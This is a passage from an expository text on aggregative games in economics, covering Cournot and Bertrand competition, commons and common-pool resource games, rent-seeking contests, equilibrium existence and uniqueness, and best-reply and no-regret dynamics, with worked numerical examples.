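while joint profit is largest at half of (α − c)/β. For the three-firm market, these formulas give the totals of 67.5 and 45 found earlier.

### Differentiated goods, complements and incompatible demands

Firms that sell similar but not identical products do not all face the same price. In the version that Schipper takes from Xavier Vives's book on oligopoly, a firm that makes s units can charge βθs^(β−1)/x^(1−θ), where x is the sum of all firms' s^β. The parameter β lies above 0 and at most at 1, and θ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the price by s gives revenue of βθs^β/x^(1−θ), so the gain from a higher quantity is

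βθ(s″^β − s′^β)/x^(1−θ) − [C(s″) − C(s′)].

This falls strictly as x rises, and the game is strictly submodular for any costs, at least when x is positive. If β and θ are both 1/2 and unit cost is constant, three firms in Nash equilibrium each produce 1.98 times as much as they would if they maximised their joint profit.

Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices instead of quantities, fits if the goods are complements, like a ski pass and a hotel room in the same resort. A higher price for either one then reduces sales of both. For one choice of the parameters in Schipper's example, a firm that charges s sells

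1/(4√s · x³) units,

where x is the sum of the square roots of all the prices. With a unit cost of 10, its profit is (s − 10)/(4√s · x³). The gain from a higher price is therefore h(s″) − h(s′) divided by x³, where h(s) = (s − 10)/(4√s). Since h rises strictly with s, this gain is positive and falls strictly as x rises, so the game is strictly submodular. Two such firms charge 50 each in Nash equilibrium, although a common price of 20 would earn them the most. Each firm ignores the sales that its own high price costs the other.

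Schipper states no condition on costs for this example, but the game is strictly quasi-submodular as long as making fewer units never costs more. At a fixed x, a firm that raises its price takes in more revenue, √s/(4x³), and sells fewer units, so the higher price is strictly better at every x. Ordinary submodularity can fail if there are economies of scale. For instance, suppose only the first few units are expensive to make. Raising the price saves nothing on production while sales are large at both prices, but it starts to save money once a rise in x pushes sales down into the expensive range. The gain from raising the price can therefore rise with x.

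The Nash demand game models bargaining. In its original form, two players each demand part of a pie worth 100. They receive their demands if these add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. At a fixed total, raising a demand from s′ to s″ gains a player s″ − s′ if the total is at most 100, and nothing if it is higher. The game is quasi-submodular, but not strictly so, because all demands give the same payoff when the total exceeds 100. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form a Nash equilibrium and divide the whole pie.

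The generalized version replaces the sharp limit with a probability p(x) that the players receive what they asked for, which falls strictly with total demand. The payoff is p(x)s and the gain is p(x)(s″ − s′), so the game is strictly submodular. Suppose that p(x) = 1 − x/100 and that two players may each demand up to 50. In Nash equilibrium each demands 33⅓ and expects to receive 11.1, whereas each would expect 12.5 if both demanded 25. The cap of 50 keeps the total from going above 100, where the probability would have to stay at zero and all demands would tie again. A Cournot market avoids this problem because output, unlike a demand, is costly to produce.

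### The tragedy of the commons

In 1833 William Foster Lloyd asked why cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted" (quoted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization). He answered that an animal added to a private field takes grass from its owner's other animals, while one added to a common takes grass mostly from other people's. Garrett Hardin's 1968 article made "the tragedy of the commons" the usual name for the problem.

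In *Two Versions of the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moulin and Watts describe a commons as a process that turns one input into one output, where each additional unit of output requires more input than the last. In their "average return game", each user chooses how much input to contribute, and the users share the output in proportion to their inputs. They prove that users overuse the process in equilibrium if they have convex preferences and want more of both goods as they get richer.

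Alós-Ferrer and Ania use a simpler version in which each unit of input costs one unit of output. Let x be the total input and f(x) the total output, where f(0) = 0 and f is concave, meaning that extra input never becomes more productive as x rises. A user who contributes s receives the share s/x of the output and pays s, which gives

π(s, x) = s[A(x) − 1], with A(x) = f(x)/x.

A(x) is average output per unit of input, and A(0) stands for the slope of f at zero. The gain from contributing s″ instead of s′ is (s″ − s′)[A(x) − 1]. Because f is concave, A never rises, so the game is submodular. It is strictly submodular only if A always falls.

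Suppose f(x) = 2x up to x = 10 and f(x) = 15 + 0.5x beyond that. Each of the first 10 units of input produces 2 units of output, and each further unit produces half a unit, which is less than the input costs.

| Total input x | Average output A(x) | Gain per extra unit of own input, x fixed | Total surplus f(x) − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
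| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.875 | −0.125 | −5 |

The gain is the same at x = 5 and x = 10, so the game is not strictly submodular. It is strictly quasi-submodular because the gain is positive below 30, zero only at 30, and negative above 30. The flat stretch of A does not violate this condition because A equals 2 there, and a higher input is strictly better.

The same holds for every concave f if A(0) is above 1, as Alós-Ferrer and Ania assume. The surplus f(x) − x is then concave, starts at zero and initially rises. If it falls back to zero, it cannot stay there, because a concave curve cannot flatten out after falling. A(x) can therefore equal 1 at no more than one positive total. Without the assumption, f(x) = x up to 10 would make all inputs tie over the range from 0 to 10, and strict quasi-submodularity would fail. Alós-Ferrer and Ania also give a kinked f as an example of a non-smooth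 technology, but they print an initial slope below 1. This must be a slip, since nobody would then want to use the commons.

The surplus is largest at a total input of 10. If three users split this input equally, each contributes 3.33 and earns 3.33. But if two of them keep contributing 3.33, the third does best by contributing 7.48. That raises the third user's payoff to 4.19 and lowers each of the others' to 1.87.

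Beyond a total of 10, a user's payoff is 15s/x − 0.5s. If the other users' inputs stay fixed, an extra unit of input raises it at the rate

15(x − s)/x² − 0.5.

With three identical users, x − s is two thirds of x, so the rate is 10/x − 0.5, which is zero at x = 20. In Nash equilibrium, each user contributes 6.67 and earns 1.67, and the total surplus is 5, half of what the commons could yield. With n users, the same calculation gives a total input of 30(n − 1)/n and a total surplus of 15/n. Ten users would contribute 27 units in total and share a surplus of 1.5.

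Overuse also depends on whether users choose inputs or outputs. In the average cost game, which Moulin and Watts also study, each person chooses how much output to take and pays a share of the input cost in proportion to that output. A person who takes y when total output is Y gets a payoff of y × (1 − average cost of Y). Average cost never falls as Y rises, so this game is submodular too. With the f above and four users, equilibrium output is 22.5, which takes 15 units of input and leaves a surplus of 7.5. In the average return game, four users would put in 22.5 units and have a surplus of only 3.75. With three users, the average cost game gives an output of exactly 20 and the full surplus of 10, but only because the kink in f is at that point.

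### The common-pool resource game

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and where whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) gives lakes, irrigation systems and forests as examples. Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker built a model of such resources that is now standard in laboratory experiments. Each user has the same endowment e of time or money and divides it between harvesting and an outside activity with a fixed return. In Ostrom's example, a person spends part of each day harvesting and the rest working in a local factory at a fixed wage.

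Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, presented early experiments with this kind of game. If s is a user's investment in the resource, x the total investment and c the outside return, the payoff is

π(s, x) = c(e − s) + s(α − βx).

Each unit invested in the resource returns α − βx, so the gain from investing s″ instead of s′ is (s″ − s′)(α − βx − c). This gain falls by β(s″ − s′) when x rises by 1, so the game is strictly submodular. Apart from the constant ce, the payoff is that of a Cournot firm with price α − βx and unit cost c, so the formulas for the Cournot totals apply unchanged.

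*Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026) gives the parameters from Ostrom, Gardner and Walker's 1994 book as eight users, α = 23, β = 0.25 and c = 5. *Investment Game*, a page in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, lists the same numbers for a later experiment by Eva Ebenhöh in which each player had 25 tokens. With these values, (α − c)/β is 72. The joint optimum is half of 72, or 36 tokens (4.5 per person), and the Nash total is eight ninths of 72, or 64 tokens (8 per person).

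| Total invested | Return per token | Total harvest | Harvest minus what the tokens would earn outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (joint optimum) | 14 | 504 | 324 |
| 46 (largest harvest) | 11.5 | 529 | 299 |
| 64 (Nash equilibrium) | 7 | 448 | 128 |
| 72 | 5 | 360 | 0 |

At the Nash total, the users invest 28 more tokens than at the joint optimum but harvest less. They keep about 40 per cent of the possible rent, which is the surplus over the outside return. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) set out to test an older theory, going back to the economist Scott Gordon in 1954, in which users look only at the average return and dissipate the whole rent. With these parameters, that would happen at 72 tokens.

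Players in the laboratory can invest only whole tokens, which creates additional equilibria. If one player invests 7, another 9 and the other six 8, nobody can gain by changing, though the players investing 7 and 9 would each do equally well with 8. In every equilibrium the total is 64, and nobody invests fewer than 7 or more than 9.

Dividing all payoffs by c turns this game into a commons game with A(x) = (α − βx)/c, plus a constant. It is narrower than the general commons game in several respects. Its average return falls linearly, so A has no flat stretches and the game is always strictly submodular. The total harvest eventually shrinks as users invest more, whereas in the kinked example above it keeps rising. Nobody can invest more than e, which limits how much users can lose. If eight users had 10 tokens each and all invested everything, each would earn 20 less than by staying out of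 the resource. With 25 tokens each, they would each earn 800 less.

The gain from a higher investment does not depend on the endowment, so changing the endowment leaves the Nash and jointly best totals the same, provided each player has enough tokens to reach them. In a symmetric aggregative game, two players who invest the same amount earn the same. *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* gives some players more tokens than others, so this no longer holds. At equal investments, a player with 25 tokens would earn 75 more than one with 10, all of it from outside the resource. Each player's payoff still has decreasing differences, but we can no longer tell which of two players made the better investment by comparing their payoffs.

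A charge on investment can remove the overuse and leave the game strictly submodular. At the joint optimum, the other seven users together invest 31.5 tokens. One more token lowers the return on each of these by 0.25, which costs the seven users 7.875. If every user had to pay 7.875 per token invested, the outside return would in effect rise from 5 to 12.875, and total investment at the Nash equilibrium would fall from 64 to 36.

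Not every problem of shared resources has this form. Ostrom calls the game above an appropriation problem and notes that users also face problems of assignment, provision and maintenance. For example, if some fishing spots are better than others, a boat's catch depends on which boats share its spot, not only on total effort. The game is also static, so this year's catch does not deplete next year's stock of fish. Ostrom presents the game as a baseline without institutions, and argues from field studies that many communities have changed the rules of such situations themselves.

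### Rent-seeking contests

In the rent-seeking contest, which Gordon Tullock modelled in 1980, players lose what they spend whether or not they win. A player who spends s on a prize worth V therefore expects

π(s, x) = s^r·V/x − s,

where x is the sum of everybody's s^r. The gain from spending s″ instead of s′ is

(s″^r − s′^r)V/x − (s″ − s′),

which falls strictly as x rises. The contest is therefore strictly submodular at positive totals for every r above 0, including values above 1, at which doubling one's spending more than doubles the chance of winning relative to a given rival. Leininger reaches the same verdict with the r-th root of x as the aggregate, by showing that the cross-derivative is negative for all positive spending. With r = 1 and V = 100, for example, spending 20 instead of 10 gains 10 at a total of 50, nothing at a total of 100, and −5 at a total of 200.

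To find the Nash equilibrium, let R be the sum of the other players' s^r. A player maximises s^r·V/(s^r + R) − s, and the derivative is zero when

r·s^(r−1)·R·V/(s^r + R)² = 1.

If all n players spend the same amount, R is (n − 1)s^r and s^r + R is n·s^r. Substituting these and solving for s gives

s = (n − 1)rV/n².

This is an equilibrium only if each player expects a payoff of at least zero, since anyone can get zero by spending nothing. Each player wins with probability 1/n, so the condition is V/n ≥ (n − 1)rV/n², or r ≤ n/(n − 1). This condition is also sufficient. When r is at most 1, the payoff has a single peak. When r is above 1, the payoff first falls as spending increases from zero, then rises to a single peak and falls again, so a player only has to compare the payoff at that peak with the payoff from spending nothing. Alós-Ferrer and Ania write the same condition, for r above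 1, as n ≤ r/(r − 1).

With four players, a prize of 100 and r = 1, each player spends 18.75, so they spend 75 in total and each expects a net payoff of 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. If r is 1/2, they spend 9.375 each and 37.5 in total. The largest r that allows a symmetric equilibrium is 4/3, where each player spends 25 and their total spending equals the prize. At r = 1.5, the formula would give 28.125 each, which is more than a quarter of the prize, so each player would do better to spend nothing.

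The kinked commons becomes a contest of this kind once total input exceeds 10. Each user then receives a share s/x of a fixed 15 units of output, at a net cost of 0.5 per unit of input, so r = 1 and the prize is 15. Three players in this contest choose a total input of 20.

Contestants do best jointly by spending as little as possible, because spending only redistributes the chances of winning. If nobody spends anything, the formula for the chance of winning becomes 0/0, so the payoffs have to be set separately. Schipper sets them all to zero. The four players can then get as close as they like to a joint payoff of 100 by each spending a tiny amount, but they cannot reach it. If they instead shared the prize equally when nobody spent anything, zero spending would be the joint optimum, and each would receive 25. Zero spending is not an equilibrium under either rule, since one player could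 spend 1, win for certain and keep 99.

Taken literally, Schipper's formula also violates even ordinary quasi-submodularity because of how it treats zero spending. It sets π(s, 0) = 0 for every s, so all actions tie when the total x is 0. But at a total of 50, spending 20 is strictly better than spending 10. The higher action therefore goes from tied to strictly better as the total rises, which quasi-submodularity rules out.

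No profile combines positive spending with a total of zero, so we can choose other payoffs for these pairs. For example, if π(s, 0) = s, higher spending is strictly better at a total of zero, as it is at small positive totals, and the contest is strictly quasi-submodular again.

The same repair doesn't work for submodularity if players can spend any amount. With r = 1 and V = 100, the gain from spending 20 instead of 10 is 1,000/x − 10, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Submodularity would require the gain at x = 0 to be at least as large as all of these, which is impossible with finite payoffs. If players can spend only whole units, the smallest positive total is 1, so setting π(s, 0) = 100s solves the problem by making the gain at zero larger than the gain at any other total. The problem also doesn't arise if every contestant must spend some positive minimum.

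## The total of all against the total of the others: best replies and Nash equilibrium

Submodularity and its relatives are conditions on how two actions compare at the same total, whereas a player looking for a best reply compares actions with the others' actions held fixed. In 1985 Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the standard terms for how a best reply responds to the others' actions. Actions are strategic substitutes if a player's best reply falls when the others raise their actions, and strategic complements if it rises. Neither strategic substitutability nor submodularity in the total implies the other, although they sound similar.

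Suppose the aggregate is the sum, and let y be the total of the others' actions. A player's payoff is then v(s, y) = π(s, s + y), and its cross-derivative is

∂²v/∂s∂y = ∂²π/∂s∂x + ∂²π/∂x².

Submodularity in the total restricts only the first term on the right. The second term is the curvature of the payoff in the total, and if it is positive and large enough, a submodular game has strategic complements. Similarly, a supermodular game can have strategic substitutes. With the payoff 10s − s²/2 + sx − x², the gain from a higher action rises with x, so the game is strictly supermodular in s and x. But replacing x with s + y gives 10s − s²/2 − sy − y², and the best reply is 10 − y, which falls as the others do more.

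### Three cross-derivatives in one market

In a Cournot market, let q be a firm's output, Y its rivals' combined output and Q = q + Y the total. The firm earns P(Q)q − C(q). It takes Y as given, so choosing q amounts to choosing Q. We can therefore write its profit as a function of any two of the three quantities, and each pair has its own cross-derivative.

| Pair of variables | Cross-derivative of profit | Sign to look for | Consequence |
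|---|---|---|---|
| q and Q | P′(Q) | negative | The game is strictly submodular in the total |
| q and Y | P′(Q) + qP″(Q) | negative | The best reply falls as rivals produce more |
| Q and Y | −P′(Q) + C″(q) | positive | The total that the firm prefers rises as rivals produce more |

The first is negative whenever demand slopes down. It determines how the comparison between two outputs changes with the price, but not how a firm reacts to its rivals.

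The second has an extra term because a firm that expands lowers the price of everything it already sells. If the demand curve flattens as output grows, P″ is positive, and an increase in rivals' output makes this loss smaller. The effect is proportional to q, so it matters most for large firms and can outweigh the fall in the price.

Call the second cross-derivative A and the third B, which is positive if demand slopes down and marginal cost never falls. Differentiating the first-order condition gives the slope of the best reply as A/(B − A), where B − A is positive if profit is strictly concave in the firm's own output. The slope is therefore negative exactly when A is, and above −1 exactly when B is positive. So if B is positive, the firm may cut its output when rivals add a unit, but by less than one unit. In the three-firm market A is −1 and B is 1, so the slope is −1/2.

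### A best reply that rises and then falls

The rent-seeking contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100 is strictly submodular at positive totals, but it does not have strategic substitutes. If the others spend Y in total, the condition for a best reply found earlier becomes (s + Y)² = 100Y, so the best reply is

s = √(100Y) − Y,

as long as Y is positive and at most 100. Above 100, the best reply is to spend nothing.

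| Others' spending Y | 1 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 9 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Resulting total | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Chance of winning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the rival spends 1, the player's best reply is 9, which wins nine times out of ten, and spending more would add little. If the rival spends 4, the same 9 wins less often and an extra unit of spending helps more, so the best reply rises to 16. It peaks at 25, when the rival's spending, Y, is also 25. If the rival spends more than that, winning becomes so expensive that the player's best reply is to spend less.

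The cross-derivatives show the same pattern. The cross-derivative in s and the total x is −100/x², which is always negative. In s and Y, it is 100(s − Y)/(s + Y)³, which is positive for a player who spends more than all the others together. In the total and Y, it is positive everywhere, which is why the third row of the table rises throughout.

The contest has the same payoffs as a Cournot market with price 100/Q and a unit cost of 1. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, also apply the contest to Bitcoin mining, where a miner's chance of earning the next reward is proportional to the computing power the miner pays for. They point out that there is no best reply to zero, because if nobody else spends anything, any positive amount wins for certain, and so would half that amount.

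### Games with several equilibria, or none in pure actions

Strict quasi-submodularity in the total does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose three people can each contribute 0 or 1 to a flood barrier, at a cost of 1. The barrier is worth 4 to each person, but it holds only if all three contribute. At any fixed total, contributing is worse by 1, so the game is strictly quasi-submodular. Yet if two people contribute, the third earns 3 by contributing and 0 otherwise. The game has one equilibrium in which everybody contributes and another in which nobody does.

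A strictly quasi-submodular game may even have no equilibrium in pure actions, meaning one in which no player randomizes. An example is two-player rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Let rock be the number 1, paper 10 and scissors 100, as with the three positions on the street, so that the sum identifies the pair of actions. Parentheses mark payoffs that no combination of actions produces.

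| Total | Actions played | Rock (1) | Paper (10) | Scissors (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rock, rock | 0 | (1) | (2) |
| 11 | rock, paper | −1 | 1 | (2) |
| 20 | paper, paper | (−1) | 0 | (1) |
| 101 | rock, scissors | 1 | (−2) | −1 |
| 110 | paper, scissors | (2) | −1 | 1 |
| 200 | scissors, scissors | (1) | (−1) | 0 |

At totals up to 20, scissors is the best action and rock is the worst. At totals of 101 or more, rock is the best and paper is the worst. As the total rises, rock goes from worse than both higher actions to better than both, while scissors stays better than paper. No higher action goes from worse to better than a lower one, and the game is strictly quasi-submodular. But every action loses to some other action, and the only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3.

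The general theorems about Nash equilibrium therefore need assumptions about how players respond to the others' total.

### Existence when best replies fall

William Novshek proved in 1985 that a Cournot equilibrium exists if a firm's marginal revenue falls as its rivals produce more, with hardly any restriction on costs. Nikolai Kukushkin extended the result in 1994 to other games in which best replies fall as the sum of the others' actions rises.

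Costs can make a best reply jump, which makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists. With the set-up cost of 600 in the three-firm market, a firm's best reply is (90 − Y)/2 until its rivals' total output Y reaches about 41 units, and then it drops from 24.5 to zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the usual tool for the proof, requires continuous best replies. Tarski's theorem allows jumps but requires best replies to rise with the others' total.

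Pradeep Dubey, Ori Haimanko and Andriy Zapechelnyuk gave a shorter argument in 2006. They adapted a construction by Huang to build a single function that every player's best reply maximizes. The construction is easiest to follow when the best reply is continuous and strictly decreasing.

1. For each output q that is ever a best reply for firm i, let βᵢ(q) be the rivals' output against which it is best. Since the best reply falls as rivals produce more, βᵢ falls as q rises.
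2. Define F as the sum over all firms of the integral of βᵢ from 0 to qᵢ, minus the sum of the products qᵢqⱼ over all pairs of firms.
3. Change one firm's output and hold the others fixed. The integral contributes βᵢ(qᵢ) to the slope of F, and the products contribute −Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is the output of that firm's rivals. The slope is therefore βᵢ(qᵢ) − Yᵢ.
4. If qᵢ is below the best reply to Yᵢ, it is the best reply to some larger rival output, so βᵢ(qᵢ) exceeds Yᵢ and F rises with qᵢ. If qᵢ is above the best reply, F falls. With the others' outputs fixed, F therefore peaks exactly at the firm's best reply.
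5. F is continuous and the relevant outputs are bounded, so F has a maximum. At the maximum, no firm can raise F on its own. Every firm is therefore at its best reply, which makes the profile a Nash equilibrium.

In the three-firm market, β(q) is 90 − 2q, and F is 90Q minus the sum of the three squared outputs and the three pairwise products. A downward jump in the best reply needs only a small repair. With a set-up cost of 600, no output between 0 and 24.5 is ever a best reply, but one can set β to 41 across this gap. F then rises across the gap if rivals make less than 41 and falls if they make more. Only the tie at exactly 41 needs separate treatment.

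Functions of this kind are called best-reply potentials or pseudo-potentials. In 2010, Martin Kaae Jensen extended the method to a much wider class of aggregates. *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses* (Kukushkin, 2015) then removed a continuity condition on best replies that Jensen had needed.

The aggregate must be a single number. Kukushkin gives an example with three players in which the first takes part unless the second does, the second unless the third does, and the third unless the first does. Every best reply is decreasing in the others' actions, but there is no equilibrium. If the first player takes part, the third stays out, so the second takes part, so the first should stay out. The sum in this game is a list of three numbers, one for each player, and each player's best reply depends on a different entry.

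When the players are identical, the third cross-derivative gives another way to show that an equilibrium exists, without assuming strategic substitutes. If the total that a player prefers never falls as Y rises, the best reply may jump up but cannot jump down. In a symmetric equilibrium of n players, the best reply to Y must equal Y/(n − 1). The best reply starts at or above this line, ends below it and cannot jump down over it, so the two must meet. With the set-up cost of 600, the market has no symmetric equilibrium because the preferred total drops from 65.5 to 41 when a firm leaves.

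### Uniqueness through shares

Selten's method of working out each player's action from the total also gives some of the strongest results on uniqueness. In the contest, a player whose spending s is a best reply to the rest of a total x must satisfy 100(x − s) = x². This gives s = x − x²/100, which rises until the total reaches 50 and then falls. Dividing by x gives the player's share of the total,

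s/x = 1 − x/100,

which falls all the way. In an equilibrium the shares must add up to 1. With n identical players, n(1 − x/100) = 1 has a single solution, which is the equilibrium total found earlier. A lone contestant's share stays below 1 at every positive total, so a contest with one player has no equilibrium.

Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, turn this into a general theorem for games in which the aggregate is the sum. They assume that the set of best replies to any given Y has no gaps, and add two conditions:

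- for each total, at most one action of the player is consistent with a best reply;
- for each share, at most one total is consistent with the player's having that share.

Each player then has a share function that falls strictly as the total rises, until it reaches zero. The sum of these functions also falls, so it can equal 1 at only one total. If the shares add up to more than 1 at some small total, there is exactly one equilibrium with a positive total.

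A Cournot market qualifies if demand slopes down, the industry's marginal revenue falls with total output, and marginal cost never falls. If everything is smooth, marginal cost may fall a little. With a demand curve of slope −1, for example, it may fall by less than 1 per unit, which keeps the third cross-derivative positive. Contests also qualify when spending has constant or diminishing returns and the players are risk neutral or have risk aversion that does not vary with wealth. Corchón's earlier theorem covers fewer games because it assumes that a player's marginal payoff falls in both the player's own action and the total. In a Cournot market, the first assumption is the condition on the third cross-derivative, and the second is the condition on the second cross-derivative. The second assumption fails in the contest.

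A kink in demand can create multiple equilibria. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two firms each have a unit cost of 1/3. As total output rises, the price falls by 1 per unit until output reaches 1, where the price is also 1, and by 2 per unit after that. At a total of 1, expanding therefore lowers the price twice as fast as contracting raises it. As a result, every split of this total in which each firm makes between 1/3 and 2/3 is an equilibrium.

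### New players and lower costs

Share functions also make it easy to see what happens when the game changes. Suppose two contestants value the prize at 100 and 60. When total spending is x, a player with value V has a share of 1 − x/V, or zero once x reaches V. The two shares add up to 1 at x = 37.5, where the players spend 23.4 and 14.1.

A third contestant who values the prize at 30 would stay out because the total is already higher than 30, but one who values it at 50 would take part and raise the total to 42.9.

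| Player's value of the prize | Spending before entry | Spending after entry | Expected payoff before | Expected payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 50 | – | 6.1 | – | 1.0 |

Entry makes the strongest player spend more and the weaker one spend less. The strongest player spends more than all the others together, and in that range the best reply rises. Both original players still lose. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that if the conditions for a unique equilibrium hold and a larger total hurts active players, any entrant who takes part raises the total and makes the already active players worse off. Strategic substitutes are necessary only to conclude also that every original player does less, as in the Cournot market.

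A change that affects one player works in a similar way. If one of the three Cournot firms lowers its unit cost from 10 to 2, it makes 98 − Q units when the total is Q, while the other two still make 90 − Q each. The total rises from 67.5 to 69.5. The low-cost firm makes 28.5 units. Each of the others makes 20.5, and its profit falls from 506.25 to 420.25. In 2013 Daron Acemoglu and Jensen extended such results to aggregative games that may have several equilibria, by comparing the smallest equilibrium total before and after a change, and doing the same for the largest.

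### Moving together and taking turns

An equilibrium is a more plausible prediction if players who start elsewhere tend to reach it. In best-reply play, the simplest model of how they might do so, players repeatedly switch to a best reply to what the others are doing. Whether they reach equilibrium depends largely on whether they move at the same time.

Suppose the three Cournot firms start at the joint optimum of 15 units each and all switch to their best reply, 30, at the same time. The best reply to 60 units from the others is 15, so they all switch back. Each firm's profit alternates forever between 675 and zero.

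If each of n identical firms produces e units above its equilibrium output, each firm's rivals together produce (n − 1)e too much, and its best reply is (n − 1)e/2 below equilibrium. The error changes sign every round, and its size is multiplied by (n − 1)/2, which is 1/2 for two firms, 1 for three and 1.5 for four. An unequal start makes little difference, because the gap between any two firms' outputs halves each round. Four firms that start at 17 units, just below their equilibrium of 18, move to 19.5, 15.75 and 21.4. The swings grow until all four produce nothing in the eighth round. After that, they alternate between 45 and 0 units each.

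Tord Palander and Reghinos Theocharis independently discovered this dependence on the number of firms. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, show that simultaneous best replies always settle into either a Nash equilibrium or a two-period cycle when demand is linear, unit costs are constant but may differ between firms, and output cannot be negative. For identical firms with equal outputs, this happens because a higher output this round means a lower one next round and a higher one the round after, so the outputs in every second round move steadily in one direction until they converge.

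If the firms take turns instead, they approach the equilibrium. From 15 units each, the first firm goes to 30, the second then goes to 22.5 and the third to 18.75. In the next round they choose 24.4, 23.4 and 21.1. The function F from the existence proof explains the difference. F starts at 2,700, and the three moves of the first round raise it to 2,925, 2,981 and 2,995. Its maximum, at the equilibrium, is 3,037.5. When all three firms jump to 30 together, F is 2,700 again, although each firm's move alone would have raised it by 225.

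Players who take turns choosing best replies can still fail to reach an equilibrium if they have several best replies to choose from. Kukushkin (2013), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions*, constructs a finite three-player game in which the gain from a higher action never rises with the others' total, but best-reply play can cycle through eight profiles. One player is indifferent between actions 1, 2 and 3 whenever the others' total is between 1 and 5. This player picks 1 when the total is 1 but 3 when it is 5, although 1 would still be just as good. If the players break their ties suitably, play reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps. Kukushkin also proves that if payoffs in games of this kind are bounded above, then for any positive amount, however small, there is a profile in which nobody can gain more than that amount by switching, even if exact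 best replies do not exist.

A player's best reply in the contest does not always fall as the others spend more, but Christian Ewerhart showed in 2017 that the contest still has a best-reply potential when the players are identical. For a prize of 100, the potential is x³/300 minus the sum of the products sᵢsⱼ over all pairs of players. Its slope in one player's spending is x²/100 − Y, which is zero when x² = 100Y, the condition for a best reply. Each best reply minimizes the potential over that player's own spending, so players who take turns keep lowering it. Ghosh and Goldberg use it to prove that identical players converge quickly when the next player to move is chosen at random. Two players who take turns converge especially fast, because the reply curve is flat at their equilibrium. If one starts at 1, the successive replies are 9, 21, 24.8 and 25.0. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response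 Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, extends the convergence result to identical players for whom each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last.

Ghosh and Goldberg show that when players differ, taking turns to play best replies may never lead to the equilibrium, even with only two players. Suppose the stronger player values the prize at 100 and the weaker at 10. There is no best reply to zero, so suppose also that the stronger player spends 0.01 when the weaker one spends nothing. The weaker player replies to 0.01 with 0.31, the stronger goes to 5.2, the weaker to 2.0 and the stronger to 12.1. That is more than the prize is worth to the weaker player, who then spends nothing. The stronger player goes back to 0.01, and the cycle repeats.

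Gradual adjustment removes such cycles. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves that players converge to the unique equilibrium if they all move continuously towards their current best replies instead of jumping to them. The proof tracks how much the players could still gain in total by switching to their best replies. According to *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025), Yakov Babichenko proved in 2018 that, in aggregative games with continuous actions more generally, some order of best replies leads close to an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than the number of players.

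### Learning from regret

Players can also learn without working out best replies. A learning rule has no regret if a player who uses it earns, on average in the long run, at least as much as any fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others. When everybody uses such a rule, the frequencies of action profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over profiles from which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium is an example, but most games have many others.

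Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask when a game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. They interpret coarse correlated equilibrium as what a cartel or platform could arrange on the players' behalf if it could not punish those who leave. For a broad class of two-player contests, they prove that if each player would strictly lose by deviating from a pure Nash equilibrium, then it is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. In that case, the contestants cannot use a cartel or platform to keep their spending low.

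The contest between two players with a prize of 100 shows why. In equilibrium, each spends 25. Add the rival's spending to each player's payoff and subtract 50. This leaves the comparison between a player's own actions unchanged, and the two adjusted payoffs now add up to zero if the players split the prize equally when neither spends anything. A player who always spends 25 against a rival who spends t gets an adjusted payoff of

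(t − 25)²/(t + 25),

which is zero if t is 25 and positive otherwise. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player must get at least the average of this amount. Since the two payoffs add up to zero, both averages must be zero, so each player's rival always spends 25.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that earlier work implies a unique coarse correlated equilibrium for Tullock contests and for Cournot markets with linear demand and strictly convex costs. Firms in such a market can therefore learn to play the Nash equilibrium by avoiding regret, even if there are so many that simultaneous best replies would cycle. Rock-paper-scissors also has a unique Nash equilibrium, but it has many coarse correlated equilibria. In one of them, the players' actions always match, and each of the three actions is played a third of the time. Every round is a draw, so each player earns zero, and any fixed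 action would also have earned zero on average.

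## Taking the aggregate as given, and evolutionary stability

When a firm works out its best reply, it allows for the fall in price that its own extra output will cause. A firm that ignores this effect takes the price as given, which makes sense for one wheat farmer among thousands but not for one producer among three. Alós-Ferrer and Ania extend the idea from prices to any aggregate. They call an action s* an optimal aggregate-taking strategy, or ATS, if

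π(s*, x*) ≥ π(s, x*) for every action s, where x* = g(s*, …, s*).

An action s* is an aggregate-taking strategy (ATS) if, when everybody plays it, no other action would give a player a higher payoff with the aggregate held fixed. The ATS is strict if every other action would give a strictly lower payoff.

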